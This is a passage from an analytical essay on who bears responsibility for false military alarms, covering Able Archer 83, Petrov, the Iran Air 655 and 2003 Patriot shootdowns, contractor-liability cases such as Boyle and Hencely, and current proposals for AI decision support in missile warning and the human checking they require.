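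Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Sceptics argue that Able Archer was too routine to alarm them, and that the later literature on the "war scare" is, in a phrase quoted by the National Security Archive, "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". The sceptics have reasonable evidence. CIA analysts argued in 1984 that Moscow would have alerted far more than selected air units if it had expected an attack. According to the National Security Archive, John McMahon, the agency's acting director, wrote that Soviet leaders had previously used international tension to mobilise their people. The Wilson Center acknowledges that most of the newly available KGB and East German files on RYAN do not discuss Able Archer.

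The argument that the exercise was routine is the weakest of these. The National Security Archive (2013) identified at least four elements that earlier exercises had lacked. The argument that the alert was limited is stronger, although a government that feared provoking an attack might also keep its preparations small and secret. The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried but found it hard to tell how worried they were. The State Department's historians, working from much the same documents, thought it unclear whether anyone in Moscow believed that a strike was coming. The safest conclusion is that the air alert was real and unusual, but that its link to a fear of imminent war is unproven.

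### Perroots's advice, and the review of it

Perroots wrote an account in January 1989, as he was retiring. Much of it survives in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, an appendix to an official history. On the morning of 5 November 1983, he read in a National Security Agency intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied everywhere, it would have covered at least 108 aircraft.

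One particularly worrying detail was that a squadron had asked to fly without its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts took this to mean that its crews were loading live weapons for war, which they had never loaded before.

Perroots told General Billy Minter, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should ready more of their real forces. Perroots replied that they would watch the situation carefully but did not have enough evidence to justify doing so, and American readiness did not change.

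In November, Perroots did not know that Soviet air units in Poland had also gone on alert and had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". A second intercept report disclosed this in December. The wider American warning system never registered the alert, and analysts could attribute the lack of Soviet flights to a national holiday. Perroots later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given had he known everything in November.

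His letter led to the Advisory Board's inquiry, which held more than 75 interviews and finished in February 1990. According to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"*, the inquiry "commended" him, but the Board's own wording was less favorable. It called his recommendation "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". It judged that the officers in charge of the exercise had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because no one had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed.

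The inquiry mainly criticized the intelligence agencies in Washington. In 1984 they had stated with great confidence that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war, and had explained away contrary evidence. The Advisory Board wanted analysts to rate each possible explanation separately on how likely it was and on how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. This advice also suited Perroots's problem, because an unnecessary American alert might have confirmed Soviet fears, while unready aircraft would have been easy targets in a real attack. Perroots's account mentions only whether the evidence was sufficient, so he may never have compared these two dangers explicitly.

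In the CIA's 1989 reply to his letter, two senior officials wrote that without better warning from Washington, "another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary US Air Force alert" with serious consequences. They were admitting that the outcome had depended on who held the job. The State Department published these documents in a 2021 volume but reissued it without them in 2025, with no public notice, according to the National Security Archive, which has since republished them.

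### Unequal blame, and what would have happened to either man had he been wrong

Petrov told the BBC that if he had passed the alarm up, "nobody would have said a word against it". By rejecting it, he became responsible for whatever followed. This gives an officer a reason to accept a doubtful warning even if he does not trust the machine, which is separate from the automation bias that psychologists study in experiments. The KGB's London officers did much the same when they reported signs they did not believe in. The American controller who sent bomber crews to their aircraft in June 1980 was covered by standing instructions, and he suffered no publicly known punishment.

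Perroots's case is hard to fit into any general rule, because he advised against an alert on uncertain evidence and yet was running the Defense Intelligence Agency by 1985. The most likely explanation is that his commander had asked for his judgement, whereas Petrov's orders told him to rely on the computer. An officer who has been given discretion only has to defend his reasons, but one who departs from a rule also has to defend the departure, and a good outcome may not be enough to justify it.

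Officials can also be under pressure not to raise the alarm. In Washington the accepted view in 1984 was that Soviet talk of war was propaganda, and people who took the warning seriously struggled to be heard. The official responsible for strategic warning disagreed with the draft of that August's intelligence estimate, but under the procedures he could not include his objections. Senior officials told the Advisory Board that warning specialists had trouble establishing their credibility. In both capitals it was easier to give the expected answer than to depart from it, and at a missile-warning post the expected answer is usually to pass the alarm on.

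If the five missiles had been real, Petrov would have had some good arguments in his defense. The radar operators had seen nothing, and a first strike with five missiles would have left most of the Soviet arsenal intact. But an attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at command posts, and a 50-50 chance of a false alarm is a poor basis for telling headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He would have been easier to defend if he had reported both the alarm and his doubts. His orders do not seem to have provided for that, but nothing in his account suggests that they prohibited it.

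If the warning had been real, Petrov's mistake might not have been as final as he believed. The Soviet Union's border radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of missiles from the United States, compared with about 30 minutes once the satellites were working. The leadership would probably have had at most ten minutes to decide in any case, and most of the silo-based missiles could launch within several minutes of an order. Still, his error would have lost the country perhaps half its warning time, which would probably have been enough for any military court to convict him.

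The Oxford Political Review argues that if Petrov had passed on the false alarm and a war had followed, history teachers would have blamed the strategists, political leaders and commanders who had built a system of rapid retaliation, rather than him or the Oko warning system. This moral judgement is mostly fair, though it excuses Petrov rather easily, since he had seen evidence those leaders had not seen. The argument also fits his own view that obeying the protocol was the safe choice for him.

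Perroots would have been in a stronger position. He had told his commander, Minter, about the Soviet activity, given his reasons and promised to keep watching, and the final decision was Minter's. The most alarming report did not arrive until December, because its source could not supply the material faster, so no inquiry could fairly have blamed either of them for missing it. But an inquiry into a surprise attack would have found the report that Perroots read on 5 November, which described armed squadrons and 30-minute readiness, and he would have had to explain why that was not enough to recommend an alert. If he had recommended one and Soviet forces had reacted badly, he could have cited the same report as his justification.

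## Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns and the makers of the systems

No one died in the nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so no court had to decide who was responsible for them. Investigators and judges did have to say who was at fault for deaths in conventional air defence, after the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner in 1988 and the crews of Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003. These crews had a few minutes at most to act on information that computers had processed. Firing a missile is much graver than raising an alert, but the commanders, operators and equipment makers stood in much the same relation to one another as they would in a false nuclear alert.

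### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship carried Aegis, which combines a long-range radar with computers that track aircraft and display them to the crew. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

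Aegis had recorded the airliner's flight and the buttons the system's operators pressed, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, could compare the crew's accounts with the ship's tapes. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments by two of his superiors.

| | What the crew told the captain | What the investigators found |
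|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | An Iranian F-14 fighter | An airliner sending a civilian identification code |
| Height in the last minute | Falling rapidly | Rising steadily, to 13,500 feet |
| Route | Out of the air corridor and into an attack position | Inside the corridor, three or four miles from its centre |
| Speed | Increasing | Gradually increasing, to about 380 knots, as on a normal commercial flight |

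The F-14 report had some basis. An operator had aimed the ship's identification equipment at Bandar Abbas and briefly picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s used. The equipment did not follow the airliner away from the airport, so he would have had to adjust the range by hand. The investigators thought the code might have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but no one else questioned the identification.

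The mistake about height is much harder to explain. When the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, the operator who kept track of aircraft began reporting that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Three other crew members also believed it was descending, but they may just have heard him say so. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure he is watching an attack rejects the data that do not fit.

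The captain's adviser on air threats could have checked the aircraft's altitude on the console in front of him but did not. He later told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, because the crew trusted one another over the machine.

The captain, Will Rogers, was watching the gunboats. He had told his task force headquarters that he meant to fire on an Iranian F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away, and headquarters agreed, provided he warned it first. The ship sent repeated warnings on civilian and military distress frequencies and got no reply. Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point because his ship had detected no radar signals from it. The first report that it was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before he gave the order to fire.

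The crew misread data that were largely correct, but the system presented those data badly. The large screens that Rogers relied on could not show an aircraft's height in real time, and the identification equipment made it easy to attribute one aircraft's code to another. Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that no one had advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. He also recommended redesigning the displays. If the system performed as designed and the design needed changing, some of the responsibility lay with whoever had chosen or approved the design, but Crowe did not pursue that.

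The head of an Aegis programme office led the specialists who analysed the tapes, so people with a stake in the system helped to clear it. However, another warship, USS Sides, had tracked the airliner independently and its data agreed, so there is no particular reason to doubt the result.

### The one letter of censure

The only official sanction was a mild one, a letter of censure that lasted two weeks. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, issued it to the captain's adviser on air threats for failing to check what he was telling the captain. Crowe recommended cancelling it because he did not think the officer was culpable. He also argued that such letters were supposed to be private, which was impossible after so much publicity. The defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, ordered its withdrawal on 19 August. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*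 reported that no one else in the Navy would be disciplined either. Petrov was treated more harshly over his logbook, although he had judged his own alert correctly.

Crist and Crowe agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had been told, but disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since an unidentified aircraft was heading straight for his ship and ignoring warnings. The adviser's failure to glance at his console was a serious mistake that may have led to 290 deaths, though if Crowe was right, it made no difference to the outcome.

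Crowe was not impartial, because just after the shootdown he had told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings and found all of them wrong. Senior officers had publicly repeated the crew's mistakes before anyone had analysed the tapes. If Aegis had kept no recording, an inquiry would have had several witnesses who said the airliner was descending and very little evidence to contradict them.

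Press coverage before the report's release, such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, presented the inquiry as a choice between the operators and Aegis, and left out the senior officers who had set the conditions. According to a less heavily censored copy of the US Department of Defense report, the task force's directives told ships to treat "all" aircraft coming from Iran as assumed enemies, so every Iranian airliner was a suspect before any operator looked at a screen. Crist said he would have this corrected, but no one received a letter of censure for it. The task force also did not send its ships a timetable of commercial flights until 28 June, five days before the shootdown.

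The case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The operators took most of the public blame for what was also a failure of directives and displays. But they had accurate information and some chance to use it, and the Navy protected them from formal punishment. Carlucci responded by promising to modify the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests.

### Patriot in 2003

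On the Vincennes, people had disbelieved accurate data. Fifteen years later, Patriot crews believed a computer that was wrong.

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks, and in automatic mode the system can fire unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In April it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Patriot crews accepted both classifications, and their missiles killed the three men aboard the two jets. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot attacked the radar without hurting anyone.

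The Pentagon considered Patriot a success overall. It seems to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The US Army Research Laboratory said friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, which it called unacceptable. That matches two jets among eleven targets, the other nine being missiles. A system can therefore do its main job well and still misidentify one target in five or six.

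The Patriot crews had little time and little besides the system's output to guide them. A British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The Army had also trained its operators to focus on ballistic missiles. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Army officials acknowledged that 12 years of this focus had let the skills needed to track aircraft atrophy.

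The most senior American review came from the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary. SpaceNews reported that the Board concluded the military had given Patriot too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The equipment for telling friend from enemy had performed poorly, and the crews could not combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other battlefield sensors.

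The last point makes it harder to blame the crews for automation bias, because they could see little evidence against the computer's classification. More scepticism would have helped only if they had had another source to check. SAC's controller in June 1980 could check by telephoning NORAD.

The problem was also old. The Board called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Similarly, specialists knew the danger of NORAD not having a test computer, but the money for one did not come. In such cases, the people most responsible may be officials who gave other budget items priority years earlier, and inquiries rarely name them. There seems to be no public record of any Patriot operator or commander being punished over the shootdowns. The Army changed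 its software, hardware and procedures.

### Why the makers of Aegis won in court

Relatives of some of the airliner's victims sued the US government for the crew's negligence. They also sued several companies that had worked on Aegis, including General Electric and RCA, for defects in its design. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them on both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

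The government argued that judges should not review a military decision. The court disagreed, noting that the Supreme Court had ruled in 1900 on whether the Navy could seize enemy fishing boats in wartime. But the relatives also faced the rule that no one can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has given general consent to negligence suits, with exceptions, one of which covers the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". The judges held that this includes undeclared wars, and that the fighting between American and Iranian forces in the Gulf was enough. The exception applied whether or not the crew had been careless.

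The court thought Congress had three reasons for this exception. Congress did not want troops to hesitate in combat for fear of a lawsuit. War also harms so many innocent people that it would be odd to compensate only those whom American negligence had harmed. And few Americans would want to punish their own servicemen for mistakes made while defending themselves.

These reasons are fairly strong for a captain with five minutes to decide, but much weaker for an engineer designing a display years earlier, when there is little downside to caution. The court gave a different reason for protecting the companies, which do not share the government's immunity. It held that in wartime the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people against whom it directs force, and that a suit against the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly. The court counted the passengers among those people,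 even though the Navy had directed force against them by mistake. As a result, no court examined whether the design of Aegis had contributed to their deaths.

Another group of relatives brought a similar case, *Nejad v. United States*, in US District Court against the government and 12 contractors. The victims' families eventually received money through a diplomatic settlement, in which the United States did not admit liability. The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, puts the amount at $61.8 million. According to the Ninth Circuit, the government also told the International Court of Justice that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. That weakens Crowe's argument that Iran bore the principal responsibility because its boats had started the fight.

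*Koohi* would probably not cover a false nuclear alert in peacetime, because the court defined a time of war as a series of hostile encounters on a significant scale. But the government would have another defence, since Congress also excluded suits over "discretionary" functions, meaning official choices that involve judgement. A decision to raise readiness looks like a clear example.

### Boyle, and who can sue a contractor

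The most likely victims of a false alert are the military's own people. A bomber crew might crash in a hurried take-off. Their families could not sue the government, because the Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members cannot claim compensation from it for injuries that arise from their service. That rule would also have stopped the family of the F/A-18's pilot from suing the government. In both cases, the families could sue only the companies that made the equipment.

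The leading case about those companies, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), came from just this kind of accident. A Marine helicopter crashed during a training exercise and its pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, but the government's contract had required an outward-opening hatch. The Supreme Court reasoned that the government cannot be sued for choosing a design, so a state's law should not punish the company that followed its choice. It held that a contractor is protected from a claim about a design defect if it can show three things:

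1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The Court refused to bar all suits by service members against contractors. It said the defence would fail if, for example, the government ordered an air conditioner and specified only its cooling capacity. The maker could then satisfy both the contract and a state's safety rules, so it would remain liable for a dangerous design.

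The US Supreme Court confirmed these limits in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* in April 2026. A Taliban operative who worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors had built a suicide bomb on an American base in Afghanistan, and Army investigators blamed Fluor for failing to supervise him. Winston Hencely, a soldier severely injured by the bomb, sued the company. A lower court dismissed the case because the work was part of combat operations, but the justices revived it by six votes to three. They held that a contractor is protected when the government directed it to do the very thing at issue, and Fluor had allegedly ignored its instructions.

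This casts some doubt on the broader reasoning in *Koohi*, though perhaps not on its result. Hencely was an American soldier, whereas the Navy had fired on the airliner's passengers, so a court might still hold that a manufacturer owes nothing to the people its weapon is used against. But showing that the harm happened in combat is no longer a sufficient defence for a contractor, and Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that companies were likely to rethink their risks and prices.

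Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Hencely* describes how such a trial might go. Fluor planned to blame the military, which could not be sued and would be an "empty chair" in the courtroom. Fluor's lawyers could demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. Suits against vendors may therefore appeal to anyone who wants to know how a decision was made, because they might be the only way to examine the officers' conduct in public. In a case about nuclear warning, though, the government would have an unusually strong reason to claim that the evidence was a state secret, which could end the case.

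Congress can also remove contractors as defendants, as it did for the companies that carried out atomic weapons tests. When people sued those companies, the courts substituted the government as the defendant and then dismissed the claims against it. The justices in *Hencely* cited the atomic testing law as evidence that Congress knows how to protect contractors when it wants to.

### Does the defence fit a learned model?

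*Boyle* concerned a hatch that one party designed and another approved. A learned model has few features that anyone designed and approved in this way. Its developer chooses the training data and method, but its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical settings that no engineer wrote individually. *Hencely* did not involve AI, so what follows applies its principles to a case the justices did not consider.

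Suppose the Air Force orders a warning tool that must detect 99 percent of simulated launches and give no more than one false warning in 10,000 assessments. These figures are precise, but they specify only a result, like the air conditioner's cooling capacity. If the tool then mistakes a rocket test for an attack because the vendor trained it on too few rocket tests, the vendor made that choice, not the government, so the defence would probably fail. It would be even weaker for a vendor that sold the military the same general-purpose model it sells to everyone, because the US Supreme Court restated in *Hencely* that stock products generally get no protection.

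The military could strengthen the vendor's defence by making more of the decisions itself. It might approve the training data, or order a low threshold for warnings because it prefers false alarms to missed attacks. A suit over a false alarm would then challenge the government's own choice, as in *Boyle*. This seems a fair way to divide responsibility if officials understood what they were approving. If they merely signed a long technical document that the vendor had drafted, the defence would protect the vendor even though no one in government had exercised much judgement.

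Conformity is also hard to judge when the specification is statistical. One false warning does not show that the tool breaks a limit of one in 10,000, so a vendor could argue that even the error that caused the alert was within specification. But if the vendor has retrained the model since the government approved it, the model may no longer be the approved product. A similar problem arises if an integrator changes the threshold or connects the tool to a new sensor, and the vendor and the integrator would each have a reason to blame the other.

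The duty to warn may be the easiest requirement for the vendor of a learned model to satisfy. *Boyle* requires a supplier to warn the government only of dangers that the supplier knows about and the government does not. Everyone involved knows that such models can fail on unfamiliar inputs. A vendor that had not foreseen a particular fault could therefore truthfully say that it had no specific knowledge of the fault and that the general risk was already known.

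The justices added this disclosure requirement in *Boyle* so that manufacturers would not gain by hiding risks. It could discourage vendors of learned models from testing them thoroughly, because many faults come to light only through testing, and a vendor that tests less will find fewer dangers it must disclose and can more easily plead ignorance. The government could counter this by writing the tests into the contract, which would also make the specifications more precise.

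A vendor with no *Boyle* defence might still win, because the injured person would have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The vendor would reply that an officer had made the decision. Crowe defended Aegis by saying that identifying the aircraft was "still a matter for human judgment", and a company whose product only gives recommendations could make almost the same argument. That argument's strength would depend on whether the officer could realistically check the recommendation.

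## AI in missile warning today and whether an officer can check it

Officers can check a machine's recommendation only if they have other evidence to compare it with and enough time to do so. Missile-warning crews have worked with automated software for decades, but the American military now wants tools that learn from data and combine more sources than a person could follow. There is no public evidence that any country uses AI to recommend a nuclear readiness level, though some parts of such a tool are already in service and others are in development.

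### Tools in service, in testing and on paper

Specialists disagree about how much AI is already used in nuclear warning systems, partly because they define AI differently. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that these systems rely on rule-based AI to identify a launch and calculate the missile's path, and that human operators then validate the result. People write the rules in such software, so the same data always produce the same answer, and an engineer can trace how the software reached it. Mishra and Reiner also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture.

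Thirty specialists at a February 2025 workshop likewise agreed that AI was already part of early warning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They thought most of it was the older, rule-based kind. The United States was probably also exploring machine learning, in which software learns patterns from example data.

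Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. His view carries weight because he is a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, but it seems to hold only if putting AI directly into NC3 is defined narrowly. In March 2025 STRATCOM had told Congress that it saw opportunities to adopt machine learning in "the nuclear systems architecture".

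The best-documented use of machine learning in missile warning is to filter out false tracks. A track is a set of satellite detections that might belong to a missile. Space Force crews follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Sodders in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a 2023 Space Force press article. That is five or six real events a month. These false alarms are much less serious than those of 1980, since crews evidently dismiss thousands of them without alerting anyone senior.

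The defence company Northrop Grumman developed the filter, which compares dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, with those of past tracks. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones and none of the real ones. At that rate, crews would still see about 240 false tracks for each real one.

The claim that the filter discarded no real missiles is hard to assess because Sodders does not say how many real tracks were in the trial. If real missiles made up the same share of tracks as in daily operations, there were only about 83. Discarding none of 83 is statistically compatible with a long-run rate of up to one real missile discarded in every 28. The developers may well have included a larger share of real launches, which would make the result more convincing.

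It is also unclear what happens to a track the filter rejects. Sodders writes that the aim is to show operators fewer false events. But John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the system would still show a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. If the software hides the track, the operator cannot catch a mistake, and responsibility for it falls on the people who built, tested and approved the filter. If it only labels the track as doubtful, the operator can disagree, though he may stop looking closely after thousands of correct labels.

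Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the Space Force planned to accept the filter by March 2025 and that operational use would start that year. Neither the company nor the Space Force seems to have publicly confirmed that either happened. Space Operations Command (2025) announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted new software for processing missile-warning data that September. The command said the software was faster and more accurate, but this does not show that it uses machine learning. The filter is therefore best described as tested and possibly in service.

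A more ambitious project was still a request for proposals in September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Its notice to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), requires the software to display data within five seconds of their arrival, and preferably within two. The software must also give each alert a confidence score and be able to run with an analyst approving each step, with a person only supervising, or automatically.

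The notice does not mention nuclear weapons, and a tool for space and missile threats could have many other uses, but a system that gives confidence scores to missile alerts could easily become a source for a nuclear threat assessment. The software must show its reasoning and the origin of its data, and keep several years of records for use after an event. These requirements would help anyone who later had to establish what went wrong, as the Aegis tapes did after the loss of Iran Air 655. The unit prefers products that can retrain automatically while in service, which could weaken a vendor's defence under *Boyle*.

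Such tools may also involve more than one vendor. Northrop Grumman has partnered with the AI firm Camgian, and BAE with Scale AI, to bring AI into missile defence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). An inquiry into a false alert might then have to separate the developer's work from the integrator's.

STRATCOM's stated plans concern decision support more than detection. General Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, said in October 2024 that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations in which time is short. The following month, in remarks quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he said that if a president asked how to carry out a plan, he wanted to offer options within a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted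 AI to help with intelligence products and tracking the status of his forces.

A tool that tracks the status of forces and drafts options is not far from one that recommends a readiness level, but Cotton did not propose having AI make that recommendation. The plans may be moving slowly. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Participants in the 2025 workshop said many warning systems are too old to run modern AI. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* mentions a tool that would instantly identify the type of missile warning crews were tracking, but only as an example of what AI could do.

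### Whether AI buys time

The main argument for AI in nuclear warning is that software could interpret sensor data in seconds, leaving leaders more time to decide. A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target, and the people assessing the warning use up some of that time.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, reply that this leaves out the time people need to check the software's output. They give three reasons why people need that time. First, testing can show that a system is highly accurate on average, but not whether it is right this time, and one false detection could be catastrophic. Second, machine-learning systems make strange mistakes that people would not. Researchers have found many of these by altering images or other inputs to fool a system. Third, the software's reasoning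 is often opaque, so an officer who wants to know why it reported an attack may need a long time to find out, if he can at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool cuts the assessment from three minutes to one. If the officer then spends 90 seconds checking the result, he saves only 30 seconds overall, and if checking takes three minutes, the whole process takes a minute longer than it did without the tool.

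The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on whether the check adds to the crew's work. Warning crews already compare satellite data with radar data and telephone one another. In June 1980, SAC's staff needed very little time to ask NORAD whether any sensor had detected a launch. A tool that only prompted that call earlier would save time without adding a task. The problem is much worse for a tool that combines the data from all the sensors itself, because the officer would have to work out what each sensor had contributed to its answer.

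AI might help with the checking. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that it could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a faulty sensor. This would be useful, but software that monitored only the sensors would have missed the 1980 fault, which was in the messages leaving NORAD.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, is more pessimistic about November 1979. He argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic simulation contains everything the sensors would report. Someone would have needed to look beyond the data to see that it was false. His claim is probably too strong. Officers who received sensor data directly soon had doubts, and an AI might have caught the error too if the integrator had connected it to the same feeds. If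 the integrator had connected it to NORAD's computer instead, it would have treated the attack as real.

Participants in the 2025 workshop pointed out that nobody had tested the time-saving claim against other ways of gaining time, such as changes in nuclear doctrine. They also worried that quick analysis could encourage quick decisions and leave leaders with less time than before. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how AI also helps to guide hypersonic weapons around sensors and defences, which could reduce a leader's decision time to less than ten minutes.

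Most of this debate is about the decision to launch, but an alert differs in two ways. A commander has only minutes to get bombers off the ground, so he has even less time for checking than a president. He can also call the crews back, which makes it easier to excuse him for acting before he has checked, provided that the adversary does not react in the meantime.

Amoroso and colleagues also discuss time pressure that commanders create themselves. Their example is Israel's alleged use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, which anonymous military sources described to the magazines +972 and Local Call. The sources said that output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many they produced. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Nothing about the targets required that speed. A nuclear alert that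 starts with a political crisis normally leaves hours or days for a decision, but commanders could still impose a similar pace.

### A standard for control over advice

Amoroso and colleagues start from the International Committee of the Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons, which calls for people to supervise such weapons and to step in when necessary. A decision-support system does not fire anything, and the danger is that it will distort what a person believes. They therefore propose that people who use such a system must be in a position to do four things:

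1. Assess whether what the system claims to have detected is true.
2. Form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendation.
3. Evaluate the likely effects of acting on it.
4. Filter the information and advice that it gives them.

This is a demanding standard, and SAC's controller in June 1980 would have failed parts of it. He met the first condition fairly well, because he could telephone NORAD to find out whether the missiles were real. But his standing instructions gave him no recommendation to weigh and no authority to filter anything. He also could not judge how the Soviet Union might react.

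Lin describes an even clearer failure, in which software handles every step from sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation, and the national leader has no other information.

An officer also cannot check an AI tool he does not know about. Shanahan warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems will shape what nuclear decision-makers believe, perhaps without their realising it. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI, such as chatbots, in assessments that support nuclear options. This seems a modest requirement. Without it, a commander might think he had two independent reports when both came from the same model.

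Amoroso and colleagues propose three measures to put their standard into practice. The first is to design systems around the limits of human attention. Screens should present results in a form people can interpret, warn users who may be relying too heavily on the machine, and slow them down when the stakes are high. Deliberate delay makes sense in a political crisis, but it is hard to defend when bombers have a few minutes to escape. Showing the raw satellite and radar reports next to the tool's conclusion would probably be better then, because it adds no delay.

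The second measure is to define who is responsible for what, from design through deployment to use. This would address the gap in the NORAD inquiries, which never identified who had refused to pay for a test computer. However, Amoroso and colleagues do not say which duties should go to whom, so a clear division of responsibility could still make the operator responsible for everything.

Their third measure is training that makes users sceptical, not just familiar with the procedures. It should correct inflated beliefs about what AI can do and the habit of accepting a machine's advice only when it confirms what one already thinks. The crew of the Vincennes showed the danger of that habit when they ignored accurate data that contradicted their fears. But the Patriot crews show the limits of training, because they had little other evidence against which to judge the system's advice.

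Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty that requires all three measures. They doubt that governments will agree to one soon, so they would settle for including the measures in national doctrine and military manuals.

Lin offers a different test, for deciding where to use AI. He considers an application less risky if mistakes matter little, companies are pursuing something similar, people have time to review the output, and someone can compare it with the truth. It is also less risky if the rest of the system works without the AI and people can limit the damage when it fails. The false-track filter does fairly well on this test, since analysts can usually establish later whether a track was a missile, and crews managed without it before. A tool that recommended readiness levels during an attack warning would do badly, because people would have almost no time to review its output and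 nobody can easily check a judgement about an adversary's intentions.

### What an alarm is worth

Even with a perfectly transparent tool, the officer would still have to judge how likely it is that an alarm means an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that a very good detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 100,000 days without an attack. The officer cannot calculate that likelihood from these two rates alone, because it also depends on the prior, which is the chance of an attack that day before anyone has seen the alarm.

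If the prior is *p*, the chance of an attack given an alarm is 0.99*p* ÷ [0.99*p* + 0.00001(1 − *p*)]. It is easier to see what this means by imagining ten million days under each of two conditions:

| | Quiet period | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of attack that day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Days with an attack | 10 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 9.9 | 990 |
| False alarms | About 100 | About 100 |
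| Chance that an alarm means an attack | About 9% | About 91% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Ten out of eleven alarms are false in the quiet period, even though the detector is working properly, and ten out of eleven are real in the crisis. An alarm is equally likely to be real or false when the prior probability is about 1 in 99,000.

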